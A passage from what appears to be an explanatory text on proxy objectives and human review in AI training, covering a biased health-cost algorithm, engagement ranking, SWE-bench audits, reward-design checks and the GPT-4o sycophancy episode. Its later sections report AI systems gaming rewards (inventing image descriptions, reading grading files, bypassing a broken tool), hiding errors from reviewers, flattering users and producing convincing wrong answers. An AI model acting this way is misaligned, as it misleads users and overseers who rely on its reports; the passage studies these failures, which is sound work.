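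The best combination of three proxies reached a quality of 0.30 on held-out experiments, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Under the statistical model that Tripuraneni and colleagues use, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the outcome about 60% of the time when experiments with tiny effects are counted. The method also assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. For example, if no past experiment added a thanks button, the past data can't show how adding one would affect the proxy and the outcome.

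### A health programme that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a deployed system's proxy with separate measurements of the intended goal. American hospitals used the system to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex health needs. The system predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

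The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital and linked them to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. The scores predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care, so accurate predictions of costs understated Black patients' needs.

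The count of conditions can understate illness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses. That would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so it can't easily explain the gap. The blood tests also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new systems on the same inputs with different targets.

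| What the system predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each target had a reasonable justification, and the systems differed modestly in predictive performance, but the choice of target almost doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors corrected little of the error. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

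The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version. These results came from tests on existing data and do not show what happened to patients afterwards. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped developers would carry out basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

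### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

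Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users reported liking the posts it selected only slightly more than the newest posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), and liking the political posts it selected less (by 0.18). The selected posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

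The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so posts by that person's answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisan content, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy if the intended goal includes a less divided public. The study covered a single point in time, its participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and the engagement algorithm had already chosen about half of the posts available for re-ranking.

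A 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It collects several experiments in which early and late engagement moved in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking, including one against clickbait | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
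| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

The participants considered such reversals rare outside a few areas, such as content quality and pricing. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This agreement is reassuring for a company that wants long-term use, though two months is not very long. The agreement does not show that using the service is good for people, since someone can return every day out of habit, just as Bob may smoke without valuing it. None of the experiments in the table asked users what they wanted, as Milli and colleagues did.

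### When a measurement stops being outside data

Outside data must not share the errors of the objective being tested. CAST met this condition because a mistake in counting heartbeats does not change whether a patient is recorded as dead. The desk's phone calls meet it if the caller has no stake in the result and chooses customers at random. If the assistant chose whom to call, it could leave out the people it had served badly. A question at the end of a chat is also weak evidence, because the customer may answer before trying the solution. The assistant can then get a false "yes" the same way it gets a false closure.

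A measure can also be only partly independent of the proxy. In the hospital study, costs and diagnoses both depended on how often patients saw a doctor. But a blood sugar reading does not depend on how much the patient's care cost. If the manufacturer trains the system to predict diagnoses, a count of diagnoses is no longer an independent test, but blood tests still could be.

Training on a measurement turns it into a proxy objective. If the desk rewards its assistant for good survey answers, the assistant may learn to plead for high ratings or to promise refunds that never arrive. A participant in the workshop described a platform where use after 7 days had predicted use after 60 days. A team told to raise the 7-day figure could send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise the figure but stop it from predicting use after 60 days.

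Choosing between versions causes a milder form of the same effect. Suppose the desk audits 20 versions of its assistant with 60 calls each, and every version actually solves 67% of the problems behind closed tickets. The highest-scoring version will still score about 78% on average, by luck alone. If the desk keeps that version and reports 78%, the apparent 11-point improvement is noise. Auditing the same version with 60 new calls would bring the estimate back to about 67%.

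The desk can therefore train the assistant on the survey and use the phone calls only for checking, calling new customers each month and never rewarding the assistant for the results. If survey scores rise from 67% to 85% while the share of problems solved, as measured by the calls, stays at 67%, the assistant has learned to raise survey scores without improving the service. Once the desk changes the reward to close that gap, the calls also influence training, so the desk will eventually need another way to check.

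## Human review of tasks, rewards and outputs

The support desk's phone calls measure how many problems its assistant solves, but somebody had to decide that this was the right thing to measure. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the share of problems solved from 67% to 75% by sending every angry customer to the same two members of staff. Suppose also that one of its wrong answers tells a customer to relight a boiler that is leaking gas. The calls don't measure the effect on the staff, and the dangerous answer counts as only one unsolved problem. A person who reads the replies and talks to the staff could object that the desk is wearing out its employees, or that this one error matters more than a hundred others. They might even say that the company should fix the product instead of answering tickets about it.

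People can raise such objections before training, by reviewing the tasks and the reward, or afterwards, by reviewing what the system produces.

### Audits of programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used for years to compare their models. Each task comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model reads the report and the code, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if its fix passes them. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so other fixes that are just as good can fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates, and the 500 tasks are those that passed the review.

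OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.
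- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One project had fixed three bugs at once. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 selected tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500 if all the others are sound. Selecting tasks that o3 failed also limited which flaws the engineers could find. Tests that reject correct fixes cause failures, so tasks with this flaw were likely to be among the 138. Selecting failures would not have helped the engineers find tests that accept wrong fixes, because those tests produce successes.

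GPT-5.2 passed the flawed tests on 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details of the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce fixes or task descriptions that must have been in their training data. Nearly impossible tasks can therefore help detect leaked answers, because a model that solves one has probably seen the solution.

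OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, where the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter analyzed the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the code examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before they read the filter's analysis. The first review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731) and the second 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

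That figure could be too low, since nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in depth. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one person claims to have audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's figure also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

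### Defective tasks in training

A broken task makes a benchmark score misleading, and in training it also changes the model. A model trained on the diagram task would earn its reward for guessing a function's name. *ImpossibleBench* used deliberately contradictory tests to see whether models would cheat, and training sets can contain similar contradictions by accident.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, September 2026) describes defects in the tasks used to train Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks. Some automatically generated tasks required the model to interpret images through an online service that it had no working access to. The model invented plausible descriptions and earned reward for them. In other tasks, it could find the grading files before it had finished, or the reference answers on a public website.

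One defect also affected which tasks the team trained on. A task required a broken tool, so any honest attempt would fail. In some attempts, the model passed by reading the tool's underlying database directly. These passes made the task look difficult but solvable, and therefore good for training, but training on it would have reinforced the workaround.

To measure how common such behaviour was, the team used fixed rules to screen 4,352 runs for oddities such as a high reward for little work. It then assessed each run in the context of its task, assessed anything suspicious a second time, and checked the most serious cases against the raw record of the model's actions. It confirmed reward hacking in four runs, all of them attempts at the same task. The team concludes that at this scale of model, hacking came mainly from defective tasks and grading systems, not from strategic deception by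 the model.

Four runs of one task are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The team also confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the grading, so it may have missed others. The list of defects is more convincing than the count, and Anthropic found similar defects when it audited its computer-use tasks. Several of the remedies are simple. The Accio Team adds the grading files only after the model has finished, and before using a task it checks that the task can be completed honestly and that invalid results get a lower score.

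### Sanity checks for a reward function

A reviewer can also examine a reward function before anyone trains a system on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

| Flaw | Question for the reviewer | Result or example |
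|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Wrong order | Does it score a clearly worse trip above a better one? | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | What crash rate would it accept rather than not drive? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
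| Loophole | Does a bad habit of the trained system earn reward? | A racing car stayed in the centre of the track because its reward favoured this |
| Missing attribute | Which results does it ignore? | A reward for progress alone ignores the passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Does it count the same result twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
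| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until one system behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Could someone else reconstruct the task? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the others is a warning. The check for missing attributes depends most on human judgement, because the reviewer has to think of everyone the system affects. For a car, Knox and colleagues' list includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators, and they note that the weight each deserves may vary by region.

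Reviewers can check whether a reward ranks outcomes in the wrong order by scoring only two imagined trips. In one paper, a car drove around a roundabout and, every tenth of a second, earned a reward equal to its speed in metres per second. If it drives at 5 metres per second and crashes halfway, it earns 625 for speed and loses 10 for the crash, 1 for leaving its lane and 12.5 for the time taken, which leaves 601.5. If it stays parked until time runs out, it scores −50. Almost anyone would rank the parked trip above the crash.

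Two of the nine rewards passed that check, so Knox and colleagues asked what risk of a crash each would accept. The stricter of the two was for a car that crosses a 40-metre map. A successful trip scores −31, because the reward subtracts a little for time and for changes of speed. Staying parked until the time limit scores −120. A crash costs 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), so a car that crashes halfway at its average speed of 1.35 metres per second scores about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71, which seems to omit the speed term, but its final result matches the full penalty.) If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked score the same when

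−120 = p × (−31) + (1 − p) × (−2,342).

The solution is p = 0.96, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes on one trip in 26, or about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often.

The support desk could use the same method to set a penalty. Suppose its assistant earns 1 for a correct refund decision, 0 for passing the case to staff and −4 for a wrong decision. Deciding and passing the case on have the same expected reward when the assistant is 80% sure, so it will decide alone even if it expects to get nearly one case in five wrong. A manager who would accept only two wrong decisions in 100 should set the penalty at 49. She can probably say how many mistakes she would tolerate, even though she may have no idea what penalty is appropriate.

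One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a car may never learn to drive, because a beginner crashes so often that staying parked scores better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or lowering the penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Some checks also take too much work to be practical. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can verify by hand that a reward for something as complex as driving never encourages bad behaviour.

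### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Comparing two trips can reveal a flaw, but it gives no overall measure of how well a reward matches what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, it is

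(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

so it ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A risky drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, for an agreement score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

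The coefficient doesn't measure how serious each disagreement is, so the reviewer still has to check which pairs the reward and the person ranked differently. A reward that ranked the parked car above the successful drive, but otherwise agreed with the person, would also score 0.67. That reward would produce a car that never moves, whereas the other would produce a reckless one.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small simulated world in which an agent has to eat and drink. The participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the agents, so it had none of the mistakes that a real expert's ranking would contain.

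In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 other practitioners tried to set the eight weights of a reward to match that person's judgements. Craft trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people, and results varied widely within each. The researchers also assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so the study doesn't show whether the coefficient would help anyone notice a missing feature.

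Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. They prove that, in the limit, random labelling errors do not change which reward is best, provided fewer than half of the labels for any comparison are wrong. A bias shared by most raters violates this condition. A developer who trains on the coefficient also needs new comparisons to check the resulting model.

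### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Reviewers of outputs can notice a problem that nobody thought to measure, but their employer may not act on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

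Several changes to training had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation for it. It released the update despite the testers' unease, because users had responded well.

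By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It described the release as "the wrong call" and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's conversations with the model and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

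The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures, thumbs-up ratings, had also been part of the update's training, so the trial and the reward could share the same error. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The users in the trial were also human reviewers, but they judged each answer in the moment, while the testers compared the model with a standard of how it should behave.

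A tester's vague worry about a model is a good reason to delay its release and investigate. In this case, the investigation might have needed only a few hours of giving the model bad plans and seeing whether it praised them. But OpenAI does not say how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, and if that happens with most releases, blocking on unease alone would stop nearly all of them.

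### What reviewers do not see

Reviewers often see only part of what a system did. A customer support manager may read the assistant's reply but not see the database changes the assistant made. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when developers train a system on such a reviewer's judgements.

In their model, the reviewer sees a record of the system's behaviour, forms a belief about what really happened and values the record accordingly:

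apparent value = sum over possible events of (believed probability × true value).

Ordinary training from human feedback finds the system with the highest apparent value. In the main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 5, an untouched computer 0 and a failed installation −5, and the assistant succeeds 30% of the time. If the log is empty, the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the apparent value is −0.5.

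| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries to install and shows any error | −2 | −2 |
| Tries to install and hides any error | −2 | 1.15 |

The reviewer is suspicious of empty logs but still rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the system makes its results look better than they are. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices some actual performance to make good work visible, for instance by filling the log with unnecessary detail. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees, and training produces a system worse than the best possible one, that system shows at least one of these faults.

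Hiring more reviewers would not help if they all see the same log. Developers can instead account for reviewers' limited view when inferring values from their feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the reviewer's true values, but in other cases no amount of feedback resolves the ambiguity. The method also requires knowing what the reviewer believes, which is difficult in practice. Where possible, it is simpler to show the reviewer more. For example, the support desk could attach the list of database changes to each reply.

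### Wrong answers that convince

A reviewer who sees everything can still approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers earned more for correct judgements. Each group judged outputs from before and after the model was trained with rewards based on human judgement.

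| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate before | Reviewers' error rate after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

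The outputs hardly became more accurate. Each question had two possible answers, and the reviewers in the first row were right less often than they would have been by guessing at random. The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the reviewers' tests.

The study's design partly explains the programming result. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The models are also small and old, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But the first reward model in the table learned from people who had no time limit, and it had the worst effect on reviewers of the three.

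Wen and colleagues' explanation is that training exploits weaknesses the reward model inherited from its raters, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers, and that later reviewers share those weaknesses. At the support desk, a manager who has always judged her staff by closed tickets would probably approve of the assistant for closing tickets, which is also what the original reward measured. The desk can test its reviewers on tickets whose outcomes it already knows from phone calls. If they approve most of the replies that left the problem unsolved, their approval of other replies is little evidence that those replies solved anything.

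### Whether an AI model can do the reviewing

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models instead. The SWE-bench Pro audit is one of the few direct comparisons of the two. The AI agents and the engineers found the same broad kinds of flaw, and the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the categories the agents had assigned. OpenAI argues that AI models make it practical to inspect benchmarks at a depth that used to be too expensive. The contamination tests on SWE-bench Verified support this, since GPT-5 held conversations of up to 15 turns about each task, which few engineers would want to do by hand.

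The agents reported fewer flaws than the engineers did, and may have missed more. The gap was widest for tests that are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests reward incomplete work, so missing them matters most if the tasks are for training. Neither count is certain, because the engineers may have been too strict, and a person made the final decision on the agents' findings too. An automated filter had also selected the tasks, so the comparison can't show what both groups would have missed.

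Other results give more reason for caution about automated evaluators. Answers that fooled the AI judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments often fooled other judges too, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient towards Claude's work. When Wen and colleagues tried an automated detector that had found deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, it did no better than chance on their own models' misleading outputs. However, a stronger AI evaluator caught what the weak judge missed in OpenAI's confession experiment, and Wang and colleagues' agent was usually quite accurate about when reward hacking began.

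An AI reviewer therefore seems most useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose 200 of the support desk's 10,000 replies are harmful, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of those and 3% of the rest. Staff then have 454 replies to read instead of 10,000, and 160 of them are harmful. The other 40 harmful replies are among the 9,546 that weren't flagged, so staff should also read a random sample of those.

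The AI reviewer also needs a definition of "harmful". It could probably list more of the people a reply might affect than a busy manager would, and it might well point out that the desk's rules don't cover gas leaks or exhausted staff. But the company, its staff and its customers should decide how much extra work for employees is acceptable in return for faster answers. If they leave that decision to the AI reviewer, its answer becomes one more proxy that somebody has to check.
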